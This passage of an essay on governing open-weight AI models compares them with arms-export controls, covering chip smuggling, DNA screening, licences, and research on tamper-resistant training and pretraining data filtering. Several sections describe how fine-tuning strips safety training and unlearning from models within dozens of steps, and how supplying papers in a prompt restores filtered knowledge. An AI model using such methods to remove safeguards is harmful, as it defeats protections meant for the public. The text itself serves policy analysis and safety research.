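Companies that host open-weight models also face competitors with the identical product. If Fireworks asks for a passport before serving a Chinese model, a customer can go to another host or to the developer's own service in China. A check by one host would mostly send customers elsewhere, as sanctions moved container ships from Hodeidah to Aden, except that a banned customer will choose a host with laxer checks.

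Governments could reduce competition over lax checks by requiring the same checks of every company. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model with worrying capabilities. Such a rule would not apply to hosts abroad, but the American companies are large enough for it to matter. It would also burden ordinary users less than checks on downloads. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* objects that identity checks on open models would destroy the core of open access. That objection holds for downloading the model file but is much weaker for renting a computer, which customers already pay for with a card.

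The attackers behind LAMEHUG could have avoided such checks by running Qwen themselves, which would have taken very little hardware.

### Chips

Advanced AI chips are the closest AI equivalent to drone parts. They are physical goods made by a few companies, and they pass through distributors, freight companies and customs. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, and smugglers use front companies and third countries much as buyers of drone engines do. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) presents smuggling as one part of a Chinese effort to acquire the whole chain of AI technology by legal and illegal means.

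Prosecutors have had some success against chip smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. According to prosecutors, people in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. Authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

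The case looks smaller beside an estimate of the whole trade. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, or 4% of that. The case and the estimate cover periods that only partly overlap, and the estimate's range is so wide that the true share could be ten times larger or much smaller.

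Policy can also change before a prosecution ends. On the day the Justice Department announced the Texas case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Dealers who had paid smugglers' prices for the chip could then hope to buy it legally.

One proposal is to make chips report roughly where they are. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on chips under export control. The simplest method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. If the reply takes time t, the chip can be no further away than

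d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away, so it could be in a Malaysian data centre but not in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres off. From Shanghai no reply could arrive in under 25 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves less than a fast one, because networks add delays, so inspectors would have to treat it only as a reason to visit. A chip that never answers would also be a reason to visit. Following these leads would be better than searching data centres at random. Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed location software by December 2025, but it was optional, and a smuggler's customer would presumably decline it.

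Nobody has shown how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers. In testimony to Congress, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (Mahmood, 2026). The controls were in force throughout that period, so we can't tell from the estimate how large the gap would have been without them. Interdiction off Yemen is hard to judge for the same reason.

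Even perfect chip controls would do little about models that already exist. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 377 gigabytes at half a byte each, so a user needs an expensive server or a hosting provider to run it. Cyber Security News' *China’s New Zhipu AI Reportedly Matches Claude Mythos in Vulnerability Detection* states that GLM-5.2, the previous version, runs on standard consumer hardware. That can't be right for the full model, because Zhipu made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 without changing its architecture, so the two must be the same size.

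Smaller models run on consumer hardware. The Qwen model in the LAMEHUG malware has 32 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on one good gaming graphics card. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. Retraining also takes little hardware. In *QLoRA* (2023), Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on a single professional graphics card in a day. No customs service could keep such hardware from an armed group that already buys hundreds of drone engines.

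Chips also last for years, whereas a drone engine is used for only one flight, so a smuggled chip keeps working long after the smuggler is imprisoned. Chip controls are therefore suited to slowing the developers who will train next year's large models, but they are nearly useless for taking a small model away from someone who has it.

### The last physical step

Some of the worst uses of a model also require physical materials. Anyone trying to recreate a virus would probably have to order synthetic DNA, and the companies that make it can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. Many of these companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have agreed since 2009 to do both.

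Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested suppliers' screening by ordering disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 of them, and reported in 2024 that 36 had sent the pieces. In 2025, a group led by Microsoft researchers found that some screening programs missed toxins that AI tools had redesigned. After their makers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work.

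Copying a model doesn't help anyone get past DNA screening, because a second delivery of DNA takes a second order and another check. When a supplier improves its screening, the improvement applies to every later order, whereas OpenAI can't improve the copies of gpt-oss on other people's computers. Screening also rarely gets in the way of legitimate users, because few biologists need a gene from a pandemic virus.

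Screening needs to be compulsory for nearly all suppliers before it becomes a choke point. If a customer can choose among 38 suppliers and two refuse, the refusals make almost no difference, just as closing a few download routes does little while others stay open. Regulating suppliers is manageable because there are perhaps a few dozen of them, far fewer than the people who might hold a model file.

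An armed group that used a model to plan drone attacks would still need engines and guidance parts, so the seizures and sanctions already used against the Houthis would apply. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, so there are no parts to seize. The closest equivalents are fixing the flaw the attacker needs and stopping the bank transfer at the end, and both are up to the possible victims.

### The law on published weights

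American export law generally exempts published technology. The Biden administration kept to that principle in January 2025 when it issued the first export controls on model weights, as part of its Framework for AI Diffusion. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time, and excluded every model with published weights. The Commerce Department reasoned that the economic and social benefits of open weights "currently outweigh" the risks.

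The rule also excluded any closed model less capable than the best open one, because a spy would have no reason to steal a model when he could download a better one. Each time a Chinese or American developer published a stronger open model, more closed models would have fallen outside the rule.

The rule never took full effect. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. Controls on particular closed models may have returned in another form, since Cyber Security News reported in 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos was subject to US export controls. If so, the United States was restricting Mythos while anyone could download a Chinese model that the same article described as comparable on some hacking tasks.

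Other American proposals have gone further and failed, or met strong resistance. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that would have covered open models, but the governor vetoed it after developers protested. Early in 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning the import and export of all AI models, including open ones, between the United States and China. Just Security argues that such bans would be easy to evade, would hold back American developers and would do nothing about misuse at home. It favors assessing each model independently and releasing the riskiest only to vetted researchers. The argument that bans are easy to evade is convincing for models that are already public, but weaker for a law that stops a dangerous model before its first release, when the developer still has the only copy.

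Such a law would face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Courts there have treated computer code as a form of speech, and the government must meet a very demanding standard to forbid speech in advance. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that no person can read, count as speech.

The American government tried to take back a weapon file in May 2013, when the State Department ordered Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its plans for a 3D-printed plastic pistol. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days, and others kept sharing them. The legal dispute continued for years, though by then the order made no practical difference.

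European Union law covers open models more directly. Under the EU's AI Act, developers who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from some requirements, such as technical documentation for regulators, but must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

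A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor an open model after release and asks them to concentrate on safeguards and documentation beforehand. That work happens while the developer still controls every copy.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw or recall a model. Recalling a closed model means switching off a service, but recalling an open one would mean deleting its official page, which would leave copies on other sites. The fine is probably more useful, because it gives companies that sell in Europe a reason to test properly before publishing a model. It would have little effect on developers with no business there.

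### The report from the House

In November 2026, after a seven-month inquiry into Chinese open-weight models, the chairmen of the two House committees compared the models with earlier Chinese network equipment and drones. A House committee warned in 2012 that network equipment from Huawei and ZTE was a security threat, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. Police forces, farmers and power companies came to depend on cheap drones from the Chinese company DJI before Washington restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

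The comparison with Huawei fits adoption well, since companies chose the models for the same reason rural carriers chose Huawei: they were cheap and worked. It fits removal less well. Replacing a model can take months of work, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, while replacing Huawei's equipment required years and billions of dollars. Finding a renamed model inside another company's product is harder than replacing it.

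Airbnb's case shows why a trade ban would be awkward. Airbnb runs its own version of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States, where an assistant built on it handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Customs had no import to stop, and banks had no payment to block. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may sell to it but does not prevent them from downloading what it gives away.

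The chairmen therefore aim their twelve recommendations mainly at users. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" that would record which models a product contains. Government contracts are a choke point because a supplier has to apply for each new one and has much to lose by lying. Auditors could check suppliers' declarations with provenance tests.

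These measures could make American companies less dependent on China. They would do little about deliberate misuse, because federal contract rules don't affect hackers like those who broke into the South Korean banks. The chairmen also want an American open-weight programme, and Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If the programme succeeds, companies such as Airbnb will have a cheap alternative to Qwen, but hackers will be able to download it too.

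## Controls that stay in force after the handover

Once a hacker has downloaded a model or an armed group has received a missile, the supplier has to rely on a *control after handover*, a limit or obligation that still binds the holder. A supplier can build a technical limit into the product, write terms into a contract, or try to recall what it supplied. A technical limit works even on a hostile holder until somebody removes it. A contract works only if the holder keeps its word or a court can punish a breach, and a recall works only if the holder gives the product back.

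### Limits on receivers and drones

Satellite-navigation receivers have one of the oldest technical limits. Ballistic missiles fly much faster and higher than almost any aircraft, so export rules treat a receiver that works at missile speeds as missile equipment. Makers of ordinary receivers have traditionally programmed them to stop reporting a position above limits of about 515 metres per second and 18 kilometres. These limits have little effect on legitimate users, and those who notice them are mainly hobbyists with high-altitude balloons.

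The speed limit built into receivers has no effect on one-way attack drones. A Shahed-136 cruises at about 185 kilometres an hour, or roughly 51 metres per second, a tenth of the limit. Lowering the limit would not help, because it would also affect light aircraft and fast trains, which travel at the same speed. The limit also works only if the receiver's maker includes it. A state that designs its own missile guidance can leave it out, and the Houthis get their guidance parts from such a state.

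DJI, which dominates the market for small civilian drones, limited its drones by location instead of speed. According to Fortune (2015), each drone compared its position with a map of no-fly zones and would not enter one. A "mandatory" update in December 2015 covered the United States and Europe. In 2017, DJI reportedly added much of Iraq and Syria to the map, where the Islamic State was using DJI drones to drop small bombs.

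According to DJI (2025), the company introduced its no-fly zones in 2013 as a voluntary feature to stop customers from accidentally flying near places such as airports and prisons. On 13 January 2025 it turned the American zones into warnings, so a pilot now sees an alert and can fly on. DJI said it did this because aviation authorities now had their own maps and rules, drones' identification signals made offenders easier to find, and the operator bears the final responsibility. It had begun the same change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier.

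So the American no-fly zones ended because DJI no longer wanted them, without pilots having to defeat them. DJI could change drones it had already sold because their owners connected the flight app to the internet and accepted updates. An open-weight model has no such connection, so its developer cannot tighten or loosen a limit after release. The zones were also a poor defence against a determined armed group, which could build a drone from commercial parts with no DJI software in it.

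### Promises by the buyer

Governments that sell weapons usually ask for an *end-user certificate*, a statement by the buyer's government that it will keep the weapons and not pass them on without permission. The seller relies on that government to be honest and on its own officials to check that the certificate is real. In 2003 a Sunday Times reporter posed as the agent of an invented company in Gibraltar and asked a British dealer for 200 Igla anti-aircraft missiles. Using a fake Rwandan certificate, the reporter got a quote of about $50,000 each, according to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003). The dealer had only quoted a price, though, and a licensing official might still have discovered the fake by calling Rwanda before a sale.

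American contracts for the Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile that homes in on the heat of an aircraft's engine, go further. Foreign buyers must let American officials inspect their stocks every year, and a government that refuses risks losing future arms sales. But *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the Pentagon did not know how many Stingers it had sold abroad since 1982. In one country, inspectors counted about 30% more missiles than the responsible office in the United States had on record. Counting methods also varied. Officials in one country opened the cases to count the missiles, while those in another counted only the cases and so would not have noticed an empty one. The GAO had recommended in 2000 that the Pentagon resolve discrepancies in foreign stocks, and it later marked that recommendation "Not Implemented".

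Promises not to resell weapons also don't prevent theft. Seven NATO countries that jointly made Stingers agreed not to sell them outside the group, according to *Big Issue, Big Problem?* (2004), a study by the Swiss research project Small Arms Survey. But Slate reported in 2001 that the Soviet Union had stolen Stinger parts and design data from the Greek army and used them to build its SA-14 missile. The claim about the SA-14 is doubtful, because the Small Arms Survey dates that missile's mass production to 1978, three years before the Stinger's. At most, the theft may have helped with later Soviet missiles.

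Inspections of transferred weapons can continue only while the buyer still exists. In 2021 the Pentagon began moving the office that monitored American arms in Afghanistan to Qatar, according to the Congressional Research Service. That August the Afghan government fell, and the Taliban took over much of its army's equipment.

### Buying back the Stingers

The Pentagon argued that it vetted buyers so carefully that the Stingers it sold posed no terrorist threat. American officials worried much more about the Stingers that the CIA gave to Afghan fighters starting in 1986 for use against Soviet aircraft. The Los Angeles Times (1988) quoted Richard Armitage, an assistant defense secretary, as saying that the United States could get back missiles still in storage in Pakistan, "but the rest we have no control over".

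Estimates of how many Stingers the CIA supplied differ widely. Slate gives 1,000, with 300 in 1986 and 700 in 1987. BICC's *FIM-92 Stinger*, a reference page from a German research institute, gives nearly 500 but mentions estimates of up to 2,000. Coll's *Ghost Wars*, a history of the CIA in Afghanistan, gives 2,000 to 2,500. It is the most detailed account, and it describes a 1996 meeting at which a CIA officer showed the Afghan commander Ahmed Shah Massoud an estimate of just over 2,000.

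The CIA recorded the Stingers' serial numbers, so it knew fairly well what it had handed over. But it supplied the fighters through Pakistan's intelligence service, which distrusted some of them. Massoud, one of the war's most formidable commanders, received only eight missiles. Slate reports that Pakistan kept some of the Stingers and sold one to China, which copied it, and that Iran's Revolutionary Guards took several dozen in an ambush on an Afghan convoy.

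In the 1990s the CIA tried to buy the missiles back. Slate puts the budget at $65 million, about twice the cost of the original 1,000 missiles. The CIA paid $80,000 to $150,000 each, according to Coll, and Pakistan's intelligence service again acted as the middleman, this time for a commission. At those prices, $65 million would buy roughly 430 to 810 missiles.

Coll reports a CIA estimate that about 600 Stingers were still missing in 1996. BICC says the United States collected most of the missiles it had supplied, but Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* says it recovered only a few dozen. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the spending. Fifty missiles at $150,000 each would have cost $7.5 million, but Coll says the buy-back cost about as much in the mid-1990s as the humanitarian aid other US government departments gave Afghanistan. The CIA probably recovered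 hundreds of missiles and failed to recover hundreds more. American forces resumed buying after September 2001, and Dawn reported the result under the title *26 stingers retrieved 200 still missing*. By then the price was $120,000 per missile.

Besides being expensive, the buy-back had harmful side effects. Alan Kuperman, who wrote a history of the Stinger transfer, told Slate that the CIA offered so much that sellers could buy cheaper anti-aircraft missiles with the proceeds. The high price also made Stingers more valuable on the black market. Coll adds that the payments went to warlords who were destroying Afghanistan's cities.

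The most reliable control on the missing Stinger missiles may have been their age. In 2001 some officials thought the batteries lasted only four or five years, but according to a Pentagon document that Kuperman obtained, they lasted at least ten. Even with a ten-year life, the batteries in most of the Afghan missiles would have expired by the late 1990s unless somebody replaced them. Experts interviewed later by RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, doubted that the remaining Stingers still worked.

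A recall of this kind would be useless for an AI model, because anyone who sold the model back could keep a copy. If a developer offered $100,000 for every returned copy, people would make more copies.

### Licences

A licence for an open-weight model is a little like an end-user certificate, except that the developer usually lets anyone accept it. Meta's licence for its Llama models refers to a list of forbidden uses, including military ones. When Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model, Meta said the use was unauthorised. Meta could do little else, because the researchers already had the weights. That same month it allowed American defence agencies to use the models, so its ban on military use now depended on who the users were and which side they were on.

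There seems to be no well-known case of a court enforcing an open-weight licence's ban on harmful uses. Developers have had some success with copyright claims. In March 2023 Meta sent the software site GitHub a copyright notice about a program for downloading the leaked LLaMA weights, and GitHub removed the program, but the weights continued to circulate.

A developer suing over a forbidden use would have to find the user, prove which model the user had, and persuade a court with jurisdiction over that user. Provenance tests help only with identifying the model. Someone who got the file from a friend may never have agreed to the licence, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights at all. Many developers do not try to restrict uses. Alibaba has published many Qwen models under the Apache licence and DeepSeek has used the MIT licence, and neither licence lists forbidden uses.

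Licences are more useful against companies than against armed groups, because companies have offices, customers and lawyers. Meta's licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Only a few companies are that large, and all of them, unlike an armed group, have good reason to avoid a public lawsuit with Meta.

### Training meant to survive fine-tuning

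The Small Arms Survey study of the Stinger raises the possibility of building a kill switch into the missile. The buyer would then have to trust the seller not to use the switch in a dispute. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider similar controls for AI models. A developer could make a model run only on particular secure hardware, but few users have it. The developer could also publish most of a model and keep a small part on its own servers, but in tests on small models, attackers could easily reconstruct the missing part. In either case users could not run the whole model independently, so Casper and colleagues see these controls only as possible stages before a full release.

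Developers who publish the whole model can try to make its safeguards harder to train away. Some methods train the model while simulating an attacker's fine-tuning. Others, known as *unlearning*, try to remove a model's knowledge of a topic.

None of these methods has lasted long against outside testers. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights slightly after it processes a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can usually undo safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps. The best tamper-resistant methods last several hundred steps in outside tests. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

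Inventors often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. They disagree with outside testers partly because they count examples and the testers count steps. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples make 625 steps, which is not far from what the testers found. But the testers also tried attacks that the inventors had not prepared for, and a method that resists one kind of fine-tuning may fail against another.

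People who intend no harm can undo safeguards of this type. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues quickly undid one of the best by fine-tuning a model on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to the forbidden topic.

Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss tamper-resistant training, and researchers have compared only some of the methods so far. Still, the results suggest a common weakness. Training a model after it has acquired a body of knowledge seems to have more effect on whether it uses that knowledge than on whether it has it. An attacker therefore only has to get the model to use the knowledge again, which takes much less data than teaching it.

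### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid that problem by never teaching a model the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from unfiltered text, and the others from text with most of the documents related to biological threats removed.

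The researchers built a filter with two stages:

1. A computer searches each document for technical terms from a list that another AI model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in. About 92% of the documents in the main training phase passed at this point.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, judges the rest and discards those it considers dangerous.

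The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter second phase with more specialist material. The classifier would have discarded only about 5% in the second phase, so nearly half of the documents the word list flagged there were probably harmless.

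To measure the effect, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge that experts consider a fair stand-in for the dangerous kind. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

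On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The researchers claim only that filtering left unrelated abilities intact, so a biologist might still notice a difference.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models still did poorly on the questions. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either. The filtered models were less resistant when the researchers altered their internal calculations directly, at least on the multiple-choice questions.

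Ten thousand steps is a large number only compared with earlier safeguards. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run thousands, and argue that the real obstacle is the data. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 creating the documents and questions, and truly dangerous material would require rarer experts. That might stop a lone attacker or a poor armed group, but it would be a small expense for a state patron.

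A more basic weakness of the filter is that it removes facts but not the ability to read. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. The researchers could block this by adding *circuit breaking*, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful topic. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing text.

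O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the text could read it without a model. This is convincing for a single fact in a summary, but less so for a long project, where the model might help by finding and combining a hundred papers that the user could not follow.

This weakness may also partly explain the disappointing result for gpt-oss, which OpenAI filtered in a similar way. In OpenAI's worst-case tests, the model could look up online what it had not learned. The filter may also have been less thorough, but Casper and colleagues say companies publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them properly.

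The researchers also trained models on false information about biological threats, which often raised the models' scores on multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better, which suggests that such questions are an imperfect measure of ignorance.

### How far the result extends

Casper and colleagues still considered filtering promising in the 2026 version of their survey, and they cite other work in which it reduced knowledge of biological risks. The survey is not entirely independent support, because O'Brien and Casper led both it and *Deep Ignorance*. It also cites cases in which filtering did not produce durable safeguards, when researchers tried to remove toxic language or a narrow scientific topic instead of a whole field.

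O'Brien and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difficulty with toxic language. Being rude, or agreeing to a harmful request, takes no precise knowledge, so a model can pick up the habit from almost any text, and filtering can't prevent that. Facts about a particular virus appear in only a small share of documents, so a developer can filter them out.

Model size may be a bigger problem. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and large models generally learn more from fewer examples. Suppose 100,000 documents in a training set contain dangerous facts and the filter catches 99% of them. A small model might learn almost nothing from the remaining 1,000, while a large one might learn a good deal. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need stricter filters, and whether a model can work out dangerous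 facts from harmless ones.

According to the same survey, gpt-oss was still the only leading open-weight model whose developer was known to have reported fine-tuning it for harm as a test before release.

### Knowledge that is both dangerous and useful

For both weapons and models, limits have usually lasted longer when a capability was missing than when it was present but locked. DJI removed its lock with an update, and fine-tuning removes a model's refusals within dozens of steps. The Houthis still can't make missile motors after years of trying to produce their own weapons, and the filtered models lacked the removed knowledge even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. But Iran can send the Houthis a motor, and a user can supply the missing knowledge by pasting a scientific paper into a prompt.

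Filtering training data is better suited to knowledge that few people need. Most chatbot users will never ask how a pandemic virus spreads between mammals, and a developer could give approved biologists a separate model trained on that material.

Computer code is much harder to leave out of the training data. Companies such as Cursor use open-weight models mainly because the models can program. A model trained without code would be useless to them and would probably be worse at reasoning about other things too.

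A developer could instead remove only the material about breaking into computers from the training data. But a programmer who repairs a security flaw has to understand how an attacker would use it, so removing descriptions of attacks might make the model worse at repairs. In Epoch AI's test on Firefox, GLM-5.3 worked out attacks from published repairs, so a model that understood repairs might work out the attacks even without those descriptions. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security.

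Researchers could test whether filtering is worthwhile for code by training two coding models that differ only in whether their training data included material about attacks. They would test how well each model repairs and exploits flaws, then fine-tune the filtered model on attacks and count the steps it takes to catch up with the other. Filtering would be worthwhile if the filtered model repaired flaws nearly as well as the other but needed thousands of steps to catch up on attacks. If it lost both abilities together, or regained the ability to attack within a few hundred steps, developers would have to choose between publishing a capable coding model and withholding it.

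Until somebody runs such a test, the second outcome seems more likely to me. The speed limit on satellite receivers works because missiles fly much faster than airliners. A speed limit can't separate attack drones from light aircraft, because they fly at similar speeds. Hacking software and repairing it look similarly hard to separate with a single limit.

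## Arguments for and against treating open models like weapons technology

If a developer can't remove a model's dangerous abilities without spoiling the useful ones, somebody has to decide whether to publish the weights at all. Some writers want governments to decide, as they already do for exports of weapons technology. Their argument from precedent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Denying technology to armed groups has reduced harm.
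2. Dangerous AI models resemble that technology in the ways that made denial work.
3. The cost to legitimate users is acceptable.
4. Governments should therefore deny dangerous models to armed groups in a similar way.

Critics can block the conclusion by rejecting any one premise, and they don't all reject the same one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for denying access to dangerous AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares training data. They group AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology and want to keep its most dangerous forms from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Hezbollah and the Houthis, both on the American list of terrorist organisations, would presumably count.

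### Has denial reduced harm?

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that controls on weapons technology have worked. Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risks, pointed out in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023) that only nine states have them after eight decades and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Hendrycks and colleagues also credit export controls with helping make chemical and biological catastrophes rare.

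The claim about chemical weapons is harder to support. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo bought ingredients for its nerve gas through front companies. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground killed 13 people rather than thousands largely because the sect was bad at making and spreading the gas. If lack of skill held the sect back, the case weakens the argument for controlling materials but strengthens the argument for controlling anything that supplies skill, as a good enough model might.

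Denial has a worse record with drones. The Houthis built up their arsenal during a decade of seizures and sanctions, and interceptions helped push Iran into teaching Hamas to make its own weapons. Supporters of denial can reply that the Houthis still can't make missile motors, and that a delay can save lives even if a group eventually gets the weapon. Both sides have a point because they are talking about different goods, and denial has worked tolerably well for those that are hard to make and have few sources, such as enriched uranium, but badly for small engines.

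Even the success with uranium required, among other things, an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, according to *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan.

### Uranium, recipes and models

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, by recording who holds them and inspecting data centres to check that the chips are still there. They compare model weights with a bioweapon "cookbook", which nobody can withdraw after publication.

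Like the chip controls already in force, the uranium comparison suits the training of new models much better than the use of published ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so restrictions would have to become ever harsher to keep working. In their 2026 essay, they add that adversaries, especially states, can match the best models within months. If denying adversaries access delays them by only months, they say, governments will want licences for new models and limits on open weights, and then perhaps on ordinary online access. They challenge supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop.

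This is a good objection to withholding models from China or Russia, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't propose that. They think that security strong enough to stop a superpower's spies would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies rely on. They are concerned with terrorists, who can't train a leading model and so need someone to publish one, leak one or give them an account.

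They also propose that countries agree not to release the weights of models above certain thresholds, such as the ability of an expert virologist. The rule would apply while the developer still had the only copies. Robert Trager, a political scientist, told CyberScoop that major powers had never agreed to limit a technology they thought very important for their security and had no military substitute for. But a ban on publication would let each state keep such a model for its own laboratories, so it would restrict states less than most arms control does.

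Deciding which models have crossed the line would be harder. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of practical laboratory knowledge that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss. The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models did about as well, and the top scores were within five points of the estimated score for human experts. On that test, several open models were close to the proposed line by August 2025. But answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, so a government could use these scores to argue either that the line was near or that it was far off.

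Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, doubt that withholding weights protects anyone. They point out that attackers can extract a model's training data or copy its behaviour through an online service. Copying a model this way, known as distillation, does work, but the service's owner can resist it, so they go too far in calling the debate over weights "futile".

Their other, more damaging criticism is that the focus on biological and chemical weapons has drawn attention away from surveillance and target selection, for which armies already use AI. An armed group with long-range drones would probably find a model more useful for sorting images and personal data than for virology, and a ban on models with a virologist's skills wouldn't prevent that. Khlaaf and colleagues would instead remove personal data from the training material of commercial models, which is also a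 form of denial, applied earlier.

### A tax instead of a ban

Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, an article for the Arms Control Association, also treat the release of open models as irreversible but reach a different conclusion. They argue that after DeepSeek showed how cheaply a strong model could run on local machines, verification modelled on nuclear inspections was no longer sufficient, because nobody can see what a user does on a private computer. They suggest treating the danger like pollution, a harm that neither the producer nor the customer pays for.

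Pan and Cheng propose taxing developers according to how much a model could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Developers could offset some of the tax by, for example, building tools that help inspectors. A club of responsible countries and companies would get better access to chips. Pan and Cheng also point to Security Council resolution 1540, which already obliges every state to have laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state groups. They want governments to affirm that this duty extends to AI.

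The tax is attractive because a company that filtered virology out of its training data would pay less, which would give it a reason to filter before release, when filtering is still possible. The offsets are harder to defend, because paying for better inspections does not cancel a published model that can guide someone through making a pathogen in the way that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide anywhere cancels a tonne emitted elsewhere. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1974 that fixed limits work better than taxes when a small overshoot would do great damage. That condition seems to fit pandemics much better than spam, so a tax might suit the milder harms and a ban the worst ones.

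### Small steps and their sum

Developers often defend releasing an open model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it raises risk above the level after the previous release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. The total increase in risk is the sum of the marginal risks of all releases.

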